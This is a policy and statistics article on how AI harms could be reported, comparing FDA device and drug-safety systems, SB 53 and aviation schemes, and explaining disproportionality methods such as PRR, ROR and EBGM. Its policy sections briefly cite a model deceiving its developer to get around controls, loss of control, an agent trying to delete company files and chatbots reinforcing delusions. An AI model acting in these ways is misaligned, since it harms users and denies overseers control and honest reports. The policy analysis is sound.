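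The exemptions eventually covered about 100 devices. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock during an operation, searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

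In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. But it continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, according to a study in *The BMJ* described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 38% of the summary reports, the device-problem field contained only "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

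Under the original programme, FDA staff had the spreadsheets and could still look for trends. Surgeons, hospitals and outside researchers saw only the public count, and they took a low one to mean that a device was safe. An exemption for "well-known" problems also assumes that the manufacturer can tell a familiar failure from a new one that resembles it.

A large AI developer could make the same argument for summary reporting, that millions of complaints about invented facts would be repetitive and a quarterly total would save everyone time. If regulators accept summaries, they should at least publish the totals beside the individual reports and keep the original text, so that people can later search it for patterns the summaries left out.

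### Where reports of AI harm come from

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project. Anyone can submit a case, and editors filter submissions before publishing them. The database and the OECD's monitor both show outsiders harms that companies have not disclosed, but they draw mainly on press coverage. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from industry.

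The press favours harms that are dramatic, recent and easy to explain. A death after a chatbot conversation may appear in dozens of articles, while a hiring system that slightly lowers the scores of older applicants may get no coverage, because no single applicant can see what happened to the others.

Some groups collect accounts directly from users. The Human Line Project, for example, gathers stories from people who believe that chatbots harmed their mental health or a relative's. These stories can preserve the order of events, which a drug safety reviewer would want. But the contributors have already decided that AI was involved, and the group usually can't examine the system or the medical record.

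Feedback tools inside the product probably reach more users than any outside reporting scheme. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. A thumbs-down button also links each complaint to a conversation, so the developer can look up the model version, which the sister in the earlier example could not name.

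Feedback buttons mostly measure whether the user liked an answer. A man whose chatbot supports his delusion may press thumbs-up. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for reporting harm, and that the existing forms did not always seem to include a question about what harm had occurred. People who never used the product, such as the victim of a scam written with it, do not have access to its feedback buttons.

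### Reports that American law requires

In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the EU as having incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California enacted its own that September with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

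The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, if death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning broadly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
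- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the law provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

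The brother's nine days in hospital would not qualify. A thousand similar stays would not qualify in most cases either, because they would be separate events rather than a single incident. A drug company would have to report each stay if it suspected that its product was the cause.

Other American laws cover narrower areas. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will not show what happened to the users. The federal road-safety regulator has required crash reports on automated driving systems since 2021. AI software that counts as a medical device falls under the FDA's device rules.

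| Source | Who can report | What gets checked | What rarely or never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors check that a case fits, mostly from published accounts | Harms with no press coverage |
| OECD monitor | In effect, journalists | Software classifies the article | Slow, minor or hard-to-explain harms |
| Collected user stories | Users and families who find the group | Usually little beyond the person's own account | Harms that nobody connects with AI |
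| In-product feedback | Users of the product | The developer can read the conversation | Later consequences; harm to other people; answers the user liked |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Depends on the state's follow-up | Injuries to one person at a time; harms from smaller models |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and facilities must; others may | The manufacturer investigates | Harms from general chatbots that are not medical devices |

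None of the six would reliably catch a new, moderate harm from a general-purpose chatbot. In-product feedback comes closest, but outsiders cannot see it.

### What a better system should require

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose two tiers of reporting. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. Users and other companies could report everything else voluntarily. The proposal draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 systems. They argue for starting with a narrow list mainly because broad or vague criteria give the agency too many poor reports. The FDA's trouble with repetitive device reports supports this argument.

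A short list of severe events, like any list of reportable harms, can't include harms that no one has noticed yet. The unknown harms in the paper's title would therefore mostly have to be reported through the voluntary tier, where under-reporting is worst. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary schemes suffer from missing and incomplete reports. They recommend regular reviews to update the mandatory list, but a review can only add a harm after someone has noticed it.

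An AI law could instead follow drug regulation and limit the duty to report by severity alone. Developers would have to report any death, hospital stay or lasting disability that a user, relative or clinician plausibly links to the system. This would bring in more reports than a rule covering only a short list of events, and many of the reported harms would turn out to have other causes. But it would also cover the brother's case, which seems worth the extra work.

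Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Because one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, they suggest that governments may need several, such as a voluntary one run by a body that cannot issue fines and a compulsory one run by a regulator.

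Gailmard and colleagues put more weight on avoiding duplication. They would send reports through existing agencies where possible, with some central coordination, so that a medical AI failure went to the FDA and an aviation AI failure went to the aviation scheme. That makes sense for AI with a defined job, but it works less well for a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice, because an agency would have to classify the harm before anyone understood the case.

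Wei and Heim also show why the wording of a reporting duty matters. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that covered only harms "caused by" a model would similarly encourage companies not to report, since they could almost always say that the cause was uncertain.

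Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, support adverse event reporting without endorsing a particular bill. They argue that existing agencies could act on many of the risks that reporting uncovers, and that the reports would show where agencies lack authority. Three of the four people who wrote the Gailmard paper also worked on the California report, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

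The California report's discussion of thresholds applies directly to SB 53. Lawmakers can choose which developers to cover based on the computing power used in training or on a measure of impact, such as the number of users. Computing power is a reasonable guide to which models might enable a catastrophe. But a small model in a popular companion app could harm many people even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold based on users would be better for finding everyday harms.

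### Aviation and cybersecurity as models

Many proposals for AI draw on aviation instead of medicine. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has received more than 2 million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had.

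Aviation also makes good use of near misses. One estimate from health care is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. An AI near miss might be an agent that tries to delete a company's files and fails because it lacks permission. Developers could use reports of such events to fix faults before anyone is hurt.

When the American railway regulator set up a scheme similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely, share little technical information and have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes.

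Immunity is also a stronger incentive for pilots than for most chatbot users, because a pilot who reports a mistake avoids a possible licence suspension. Most chatbot users have no licence to lose and need some other reason to report. Protected reporting could still work well for employees of AI companies, who may see an agent evade a control long before the public knows of it.

Good reporting in aviation may be due partly to how easy its incidents are to recognise. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike is sudden and has an obvious cause, and several trained people may notice it. The harm from a chatbot that gradually draws someone away from friends has none of these features, and in that respect it is much more like harm from a drug.

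Cybersecurity may be a closer match for AI as a product, because it also deals with software that changes often and that many companies build on. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, a US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate the response to software flaws. Researchers now commonly report a flaw to the developer and give them time to fix it before publishing. Gailmard and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. They also point to a 2022 federal law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours once the final rules are in place, and that allows anyone else to report voluntarily.

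There is some evidence that compulsory reporting improves security. A 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, probably because companies took more care when they knew they would have to disclose a failure.

A software flaw usually has a definite location, and an engineer can often reproduce and patch it. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model. The same prompt may produce a harmful answer only once in a thousand attempts. Publishing a prompt that defeats a safeguard may help attackers before a fix exists. Harm from a chatbot can also be harder to detect than a security breach, because the evidence is often in a home or a hospital rather than in the company's own systems.

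Cybersecurity's methods therefore work well for stolen models, bypassed safeguards and agents that break into other systems. They help much less with dependence, delusion or bad medical advice, because a useful report of these harms has to include what happened to the person after the conversation ended.

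## Calculating which events are reported more than expected

EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, held about 31 million reports at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*. Nobody can read that many, or calculate rates of harm from them without knowing how many people took each drug. Disproportionality analysis needs only the reports, because it checks whether one event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug.

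### The two-by-two table

The calculation takes one drug and one event and sorts every report in the database into four groups.

| | The event | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b | a + b |
| All other drugs | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)). The numerator is the event's share of the reports on the drug, and the denominator is its share of the reports on all other drugs. If 2% of the reports on a sleeping pill mention falls, and 1% of the reports on other drugs do, the PRR is 2.

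The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It divides a/b, the number of reports of the event for each report of something else, by c/d, the same figure for other drugs, which gives ad/bc. For the sleeping pill, the ROR is (2/98) / (1/99), or about 2.02.

The event appears in a fraction (a+c)/N of all reports in the database. If the drug and the event were unrelated, about the same fraction of the drug's a+b reports would mention the event, so the expected count, E, is (a+b)(a+c)/N. Dividing the observed count, a, by E gives another ratio, which is usually close to the PRR.

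With all three ratios, a value of 1 means that the event is as common among the drug's reports as among other reports. The comparison assumes that the other drugs are a varied mix and that most of them do not cause the event. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that, when these assumptions hold, the other drugs' reports reflect how often the event occurs in patients taking any medicine.

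### Rifabutin and uveitis

In 1993, a US task force recommended the antibiotic rifabutin for preventing a bacterial infection in people with advanced HIV. CDC's *Uveitis Associated with Rifabutin Therapy* warned of a link between the drug and uveitis, a painful eye inflammation that can cause loss of vision. The statistician Andy Grieve gives the counts from one reporting database in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*.

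| | Uveitis | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |
| Total | 795 | 591,972 | 592,767 |

The calculation runs as follows:

- Uveitis as a share of rifabutin reports: 41/55 = 0.7455, or about 75%.
- Uveitis as a share of reports on other drugs: 754/592,712 = 0.001272, or about 0.13%.
- PRR: 0.7455/0.001272 ≈ 586.
- ROR: (41 × 591,958)/(14 × 754) ≈ 2,299.
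- Expected count: (55 × 795)/592,767 ≈ 0.074.
- Observed over expected: 41/0.074 ≈ 556, using the unrounded expected count.

The database held 41 reports of uveitis with rifabutin, when fewer than 0.1 would be expected. The ROR is almost four times the PRR because uveitis accounts for 41 of the 55 rifabutin reports, leaving only 14 in cell b. When an event makes up a small share of a drug's reports, as with the sleeping pill, the two measures are nearly equal. The observed-to-expected ratio is slightly lower than the PRR because its baseline includes rifabutin's own 41 cases, which the PRR's baseline excludes.

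A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. For the ROR, the 95% interval is

exp( ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ).

For rifabutin, the four fractions add up to 0.097, and the square root is 0.312. The interval therefore runs from about 1,250 to 4,240, and most of its width comes from the smallest cell, the 14 other reports. For the PRR, the square root becomes √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d)), which gives an interval of about 494 to 695.

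The chi-squared statistic tests whether the drug and the event are independent:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)].

It comes to about 22,740 here. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance in about one in 20 tables with no real association.

### Why the ratios do not measure risk

The table contains only people for whom somebody sent a report, so it would look the same whether 1,000 people or a million had taken rifabutin. None of the three measures estimates risk. A PRR of 586 does not mean that rifabutin multiplies the risk of uveitis by 586, nor did three-quarters of the patients on the drug develop it. The FDA also warns that the association behind these measures is purely statistical and cannot be read as causal.

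The ratio can even rise when a drug gets safer. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, of which 10 mention uveitis and 500 mention nausea, and uveitis makes up 1% of the reports on other drugs. The PRR for uveitis is 1. The company then switches to a tablet that causes no nausea. Over the next period the drug gets 500 reports, 10 of them for uveitis, and the PRR rises to 2 even though the drug causes no more uveitis than before.

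Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) argued for the ROR over the PRR because analysts can treat the database as a case-control study, with reports of the event as cases and reports of other events as controls. The ROR approximates a relative risk if the control events are unrelated to the drug and if people's readiness to report does not depend on the combination of drug and event. Both are large assumptions that the reports alone can't confirm.

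EMA cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality ratios and the relative risks from epidemiological studies. Drug-event pairs with high ratios are therefore a sensible place to look for dangerous drugs, but no one can convert a particular ratio into a particular risk.

A 2026 study, *Uveitis in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, searched the FDA's reports for links between uveitis and seven drugs used for bowel disease, and used the results only to detect signals. For three of the drugs, it also followed patients through nationwide insurance claims, which, unlike the FDA's reports, show how many people took each drug.

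### From a ratio to a flag

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), written at the British drug regulator, sets out the best-known rule for which ratios reviewers should follow up. The rule flags a drug-event pair if it has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Rifabutin and uveitis meet all three criteria by a wide margin.

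They applied the rule to Yellow Card reports on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. For 1996 to 1998, it flagged 481 pairs, or about 32 per drug. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, about 82 pairs, needed further evaluation. That is a manageable number, but the exercise could not show how many real reactions the rule missed.

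The 13% illustrates a permanent weakness of the method. People take a drug because they are ill, so symptoms of that illness appear in the drug's reports much more often than in the rest of the database. A diabetes drug will have a high ratio for high blood sugar even if it works.

Another common rule uses the lower end of the confidence interval. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the conditions as a lower 95% limit above 1 and at least three reports, or five in a stricter version. Some researchers combine the rules. For example, *Cardiovascular adverse events associated with antibody-drug conjugates (ADCs)* accepted a pair only if it passed both the ROR test and the PRR test.

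EMA calls a pair that passes such a rule a "signal of disproportionate reporting", as distinct from a signal that a reviewer has judged worth investigating.

### Why small counts mislead

Ratios are least reliable for drug-event pairs with only one or two reports, which is when a new harm first appears. Grieve gives the example of a drug with one report of an event and 100 reports of other events. Among all other drugs, the event accounts for 5 of 1,085 reports, so the PRR is 2.1. One more report of the event doubles the PRR to 4.3. The 95% intervals for the ROR are about 0.25 to 19 with one report and 0.8 to 23 with two, so both are compatible with no association.

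The size of the database makes this worse. EMA monitored 2,799 active substances in 2025, and MedDRA has about 25,000 preferred terms, so there are about 70 million possible substance-event pairs. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) reports that most pairs in the FDA's data have a count of 0 or 1.

Suppose a million drug-event pairs have no real association and an expected count of 0.01 reports each. If reports arrive independently, the number for each pair follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance that a pair has at least one report is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. About 10,000 pairs will therefore have a report, and each will have an observed-to-expected ratio of at least 100. An analyst who sorted the pairs by ratio would find the top of the list full of pairs whose ratios were high only by chance.

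Requiring at least three cases removes nearly all of these, but the rule is crude. It treats three reports when 0.001 were expected the same as three when 1.4 were expected, and both ratios are above 2.

### Shrinkage and the information component

A more gradual solution is shrinkage, which moves each ratio towards 1 and moves it furthest when there is little data. The WHO programme's database uses a shrunk measure called the information component (IC). In its simple form,

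IC = log₂( (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5) ).

An information component (IC) of 0 means that the event is reported with the drug as often as expected, 1 means twice as often, and 2 means four times as often. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts works like a small amount of made-up evidence that the drug and the event are unrelated. Real reports outweigh this evidence once there are enough of them.

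With one case against 0.01 expected, the raw ratio is 100. Adding 0.5 to both numbers gives 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, and an IC of 1.6. With three cases against 0.3 expected, the raw ratio is 10, but the shrunk ratio is 3.5/0.8, or about 4.4, and the IC is 2.1. Shrinkage reverses the ranking of the two pairs, which is surely right, since a single report could be a coding error.

The IC also has an interval, and the usual rule flags a pair if the lower limit is above 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. For the single case, the 95% interval for the shrunk ratio runs from about 0.2 to 9, so the rule doesn't flag the pair. For the three cases, it runs from about 1.06 to 10, which is just enough for the rule to flag the pair.

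### DuMouchel's empirical Bayes method

The simple IC adds one half to both the observed and expected counts for every pair. DuMouchel's method uses the database to estimate how much to shrink the observed-to-expected ratios. The FDA uses a later version, the Multi-Item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, in its routine monitoring of drug reports.

The method starts by assuming that a pair's observed count n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where E is the pair's expected count. The analyst wants to know λ, the pair's underlying reporting ratio without the chance variation in who reported that year, but can observe only n.

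The calculation also needs a prior, which describes how λ varies across all pairs before anyone looks at a particular one. DuMouchel built it from two gamma distributions. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/β. A pair's λ comes from the first distribution with probability P and from the second with probability 1 − P. With two distributions, the prior can describe a database in which most pairs have ratios near 1 and a minority have much higher ones, which a single gamma distribution would fit poorly.

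This gives five unknowns: P, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂. The analyst chooses the values that make the whole table of observed counts most probable. The method is called *empirical* Bayes because the prior comes from the data rather than from expert opinion.

Finally, the analyst updates the prior for each pair. The parameters of each gamma distribution become α + n and β + E, and its weight rises or falls according to how well it predicted n. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is the central estimate of λ after this update. EB05 is a more cautious estimate, with a 95% probability under the model that λ is higher. Analysts typically flag pairs with an EB05 of at least 2.

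An invented prior shows the effect. Suppose 90% of pairs come from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 (α = β = 4) and 10% from one with a mean of 10 (α = 1, β = 0.1). If a pair has one report against 0.01 expected, the probability that it belongs to the high group rises from 10% to 48%. Its EBGM therefore falls between the two groups' means, at 3.8. Its EB05 is only 0.6, because the pair still has about an even chance of belonging to the low group. The table compares this with the simple IC's shrinkage.

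| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio with 0.5 added to both | EBGM | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 | 91 | 77 |
| 41 (rifabutin) | 0.074 | 556 | 72 | 239 | 184 |

The first and third rows have the same raw ratio and differ only after shrinkage. In the rifabutin row, adding the fixed 0.5 to an expected count of 0.074 makes it almost eight times larger, so the ratio falls from 556 to 72 even though 41 reports are plenty of evidence. DuMouchel's method shrinks the ratio less because, with this prior, 41 reports make it almost certain that the pair belongs to the high group. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to investigate, since 72 is still very high.

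The simple IC is in fact a special case of the same model, with a single gamma distribution and both parameters set to 0.5.

Shrinkage in a real database can be much stronger than in this example. In data that the FDA plotted, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 had an EBGM close to 1. To reach an EBGM above 5, a pair needed a raw ratio of about 10,000 if it had two reports, about 100 if it had 10, and about 10 if it had 20.

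### False alarms and missed signals

The choice between the PRR, the ROR and the Bayesian measures matters less than the thresholds used with them. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 detection rules, based on five measures, on seven databases, using 220 products with known reactions. The thresholds strongly affected performance, but the choice of measure did not change the achievable performance, so they advised choosing a measure that is easy to run and interpret.

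The next table applies five rules to four drug-event pairs. It assumes a large database and, except for rifabutin, an event that makes up a small share of the drug's reports. Under these assumptions, the PRR and ROR are close to the observed-to-expected ratio. The last column represents a common event, such as a heart attack, that the drug makes somewhat more frequent.

| Rule | 1 against 0.01 | 3 against 0.3 | Rifabutin | 120 against 80 |
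|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cases, PRR ≥ 2, χ² ≥ 4 | No | Flag | Flag | No |
| 3 cases, lower limit of ROR > 1 | No | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 5 cases, lower limit of ROR > 1 | No | No | Flag | Flag |
| Lower limit of IC > 0 | No | Flag, barely | Flag | Flag |
| EB05 ≥ 2, with the invented prior | No | No | Flag | No |

All five rules flag rifabutin and none flags the single report, but they differ on the two pairs in between, where reviewers most need help.

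Raising the minimum number of cases reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real effects. Among a million unrelated pairs with 0.3 expected reports each, about 3,600 will reach three reports by chance, but only about 16 will reach five. If a drug multiplies reports of an event by 10, so that the average count is 3 instead of 0.3, the pair has a 42% chance of still being below three reports and an 82% chance of being below five. Most such pairs will reach the minimum as reports accumulate.

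Raising the minimum ratio can cause harms to be missed for longer, because the ratio may not rise as reports accumulate. The pair with 120 reports against 80 expected has a ratio of 1.5, and may still have that ratio at 1,200 reports against 800. A rule that requires a ratio of 2 would never flag it, even though the drug might be causing more harm in total than rifabutin. EMA recommends controlling false alarms through the number of reports for much the same reason, warning that setting the threshold for the lower confidence limit above 1 could miss reactions with a modest relative risk.

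I also would not rely on a lower limit above 1 in every case, because that threshold is very easy to pass in a huge database.

With 10,500 reports against 10,000 expected, the lower limit for the ratio of observed to expected reports is about 1.03, but a small bias in how people report could easily produce a 5% excess.

False alarms also take up money and attention. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, 68% of which came from screening EudraVigilance. It closed 74% of the 1,201 without validating them and sent 33, about one in 36, to the EU's drug safety committee. Each closed case took up a reviewer's time, though it was not necessarily a statistical fluke, since a flag can also point to a reaction that doctors already know about.

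Reviewers can save effort by looking first at the events that matter most to patients, and EMA keeps a list of important medical events for this purpose. EMA also advises screening at the level of MedDRA's preferred terms, because none of the formally defined groups of terms has worked better for routine detection. It makes an exception for terms so similar that someone reporting a single patient might not know which to choose. So grouping terms has limited value when reports of a new harm are scattered across several codes.

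The best threshold may also change as a product ages. Candore and colleagues found that precision, the share of flags that correspond to real reactions, fell over a product's lifetime with every method they used. EMA therefore suggests that reviewers could put more effort into newer products, or use different thresholds for older ones.

### Stratification and subgrouping

A single table for the whole database can mislead if a drug's users differ from the other people in the database. Suppose a database has 10,000 reports on children, 500 of which mention seizures with fever, and 90,000 reports on adults, 90 of which mention them. A children's medicine has 900 reports on children and 100 on adults, and 45 of these 1,000 reports mention such seizures.

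The single table gives an expected count of 1,000 × 590/100,000, or 5.9, and an observed-to-expected ratio of 7.6. The medicine's ratio is high only because most of its reports are on children. Of all the reports on children, 5% mention these seizures, so the medicine's 900 reports on children should include 45. Its adult reports add another 0.1, which brings the expected count to 45.1 and the ratio to 1.0.

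Stratification means calculating the expected count within each group and then adding up the results. It corrects for differences such as age, but the combined result can hide a harm that affects only some patients.

Another hypothetical drug has 100 reports on children and 900 on adults, and an event makes up 1% of reports at every age, so the expected counts are 1 and 9. The drug causes the event only in children, and the observed counts are 5 and 9. Stratification gives a combined 14 observed reports against 10 expected, a ratio of 1.4 that could easily be chance. Subgroup analysis, which tests each group separately, gives 5 observed against 1 expected for children. With the simple IC, the children's result passes the usual threshold but the combined result does not.

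EMA reports that subgroup analysis consistently performed better than stratification. In large international databases, it also improved sensitivity (the share of real reactions flagged) and precision compared with using a single table. The most promising ways to divide the data were by age and by the country or region of the report. Small databases may not benefit, because each division leaves fewer reports per group and adds another set of tests that can raise false alarms.

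The FDA compared propylthiouracil and methimazole by age group. Doctors had used the two drugs interchangeably for over 60 years in children with Graves' disease, which causes an overactive thyroid. The EBGM for severe liver injury was higher with propylthiouracil, especially in patients aged 17 or younger, and the intervals from EB05 to EB95 for the two drugs did not overlap. The FDA's reviewers had expected the liver signal for propylthiouracil but were surprised that methimazole looked safer.

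Analysts can also group reports by date, which helps when a product changes. Suppose a drug has 200 reports of an event over 10 years, against 200 expected, and then a faulty batch produces 20 reports in one month, against 2 expected. The ratio for that month is 10, but the ratio for the whole period is 220 to 202, or 1.09, which is unlikely to stand out.

Some regulators also track the number of reports on each product over time, which can reveal manufacturing faults, growing abuse or new off-label uses. These counts also jump when sales grow or a news story prompts reports of old cases. Tracking changes in the disproportionality ratio avoids part of that problem, since general publicity about a drug tends to increase reports of all its events together. But a ratio calculated from years of accumulated reports is slow to reflect a sudden change, and EMA notes that little research has tested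 how well either approach works.

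## Where disproportionality analysis has failed in drug safety

Nobody has a complete list of what every drug does, so researchers test disproportionality analysis on reactions they already have good reason to think are real. The method does much better than chance in these tests, but it misses many reactions. It misses some because there are too few reports. It misses others because of the way people report, and collecting more reports of the same kind would not fix that.

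### Accuracy against known reactions

To run such a test, researchers assemble a reference set of real reactions and negative controls, which are drug-event pairs that almost certainly have no causal link. They score each pair, for example with a shrunk ratio, and check whether the real reactions score higher than the controls. Researchers usually summarize the result as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen control. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

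A widely used reference set from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, an American research project, covers 181 drugs but only four events: heart attack, kidney failure, liver injury and upper gastrointestinal bleeding. In *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues started from 165 real reactions and 194 controls in this set. The FDA's reports alone gave an AUC of 0.78. Adding insurance claims and web search logs raised it to 0.87.

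Both figures are probably too high. Harpaz and colleagues acknowledge that experts often classify a reaction as real in part because of the reports, so the test partly checks the reports against themselves. Doctors may also be more willing to report a reaction once they have read about it, which would make an old, well-known reaction easier to detect than a new one.

A harder test uses only the reports that existed before a reaction became well known. For *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (2014), Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues collected 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, along with 75 controls. They scored each drug-reaction pair with the FDA's empirical Bayes method, using the reports available at the end of each earlier year.

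| Reports up to | AUC | Median EBGM, real reactions | Median EBGM, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.54 |
| September 2013 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.59 |

The medians are more worrying than the AUCs. Real reactions tended to rank above the controls, but half had an EBGM of 1.65 or less, even with all the reports. EB05, the cautious version of the score, is lower still, so the common rule of flagging pairs with an EB05 of at least 2 would have missed at least half of the real reactions.

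The FDA can start investigating a reaction up to two years before it changes the label, so it may already have been investigating these reactions by the time of the 2011 reports. The reference set also leaves out drug abuse, dependence and withdrawal, because those cases are hard to identify in the data.

The later study detected the 2013 reactions earlier by combining the FDA's reports with insurance claims and medical literature. But about 10% of them still could not be detected before the label change, even when the researchers accepted false alarms on 30% of the controls.

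Changing the formula does not help much. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* reviews a comparison of detection rules across seven databases, in which gains in sensitivity often came with losses in precision. The paper attributes the fall in precision over a drug's lifetime partly to increasingly varied patients and off-label uses, which add reports that have little to do with the drug.

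### Earlier flags and slow withdrawals

A regulator also needs to know whether the statistics would have flagged harms sooner than its existing methods. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied a PRR screen retrospectively to the EU's reports. Between September 2003 and March 2007, the labels of 191 products gained 532 reactions, of which 405 were important medical events.

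The screen flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. It flagged another 79 (20%) too late to help and never flagged the remaining 109 (27%) during the study. It also produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. Evaluating that many flags seems reasonable to get two and a half years' warning of a serious harm.

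However, the average covers only the 217 successes. Regulators eventually found all 405 reactions, so the study cannot show how many harms both the statistics and the regulators missed. The researchers found a clear explanation for all but 77 of the 188 late or missing flags.

Detecting a harm early does not guarantee early action either. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the time from the first published report of a reaction to the drug's first withdrawal in any country. The median was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960, though a quarter of those later drugs took eight years or more. Reactions reported sooner after launch did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals.

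Some of that delay is reasonable. Many isolated case reports lead nowhere, and the first report of a real harm is easier to pick out in hindsight, especially in a study that includes only withdrawn drugs. Case reports were the best evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals, so regulators often had to act on weak evidence or wait. They also disagreed about what to do. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

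### Masking

Every ratio in disproportionality analysis depends on how often an adverse event appears in reports on other drugs. If one of those drugs has a huge number of reports of the event, those reports raise the expected count for other drugs and can hide a new drug's signal, an effect called masking.

Suppose a new drug has 500 reports, six of which (1.2%) mention an event. The other drugs have 100,000 reports, of which 2,000 (2%) mention it, so the new drug's PRR is 0.6 and it looks safer than average. But 1,500 of those 2,000 reports concern a single old drug, which has 5,000 reports in total. Without the old drug, the event appears in 500 of 95,000 reports, or about 0.5%. The new drug's PRR then rises to 2.3, with a chi-squared of 4.3, enough to meet the British regulator's rule for a signal.

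*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured the effect for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Without bias, the RORs for the 34 drugs used as negative controls should have been close to 1, but their median was 0.16. Tenofovir, an HIV drug that has been the subject of lawsuits, and drugs that slow bone loss together accounted for 58% of all cases. Removing the reports on those drugs raised the controls' median to 0.38, and also removing reports on steroids raised it to 0.44.

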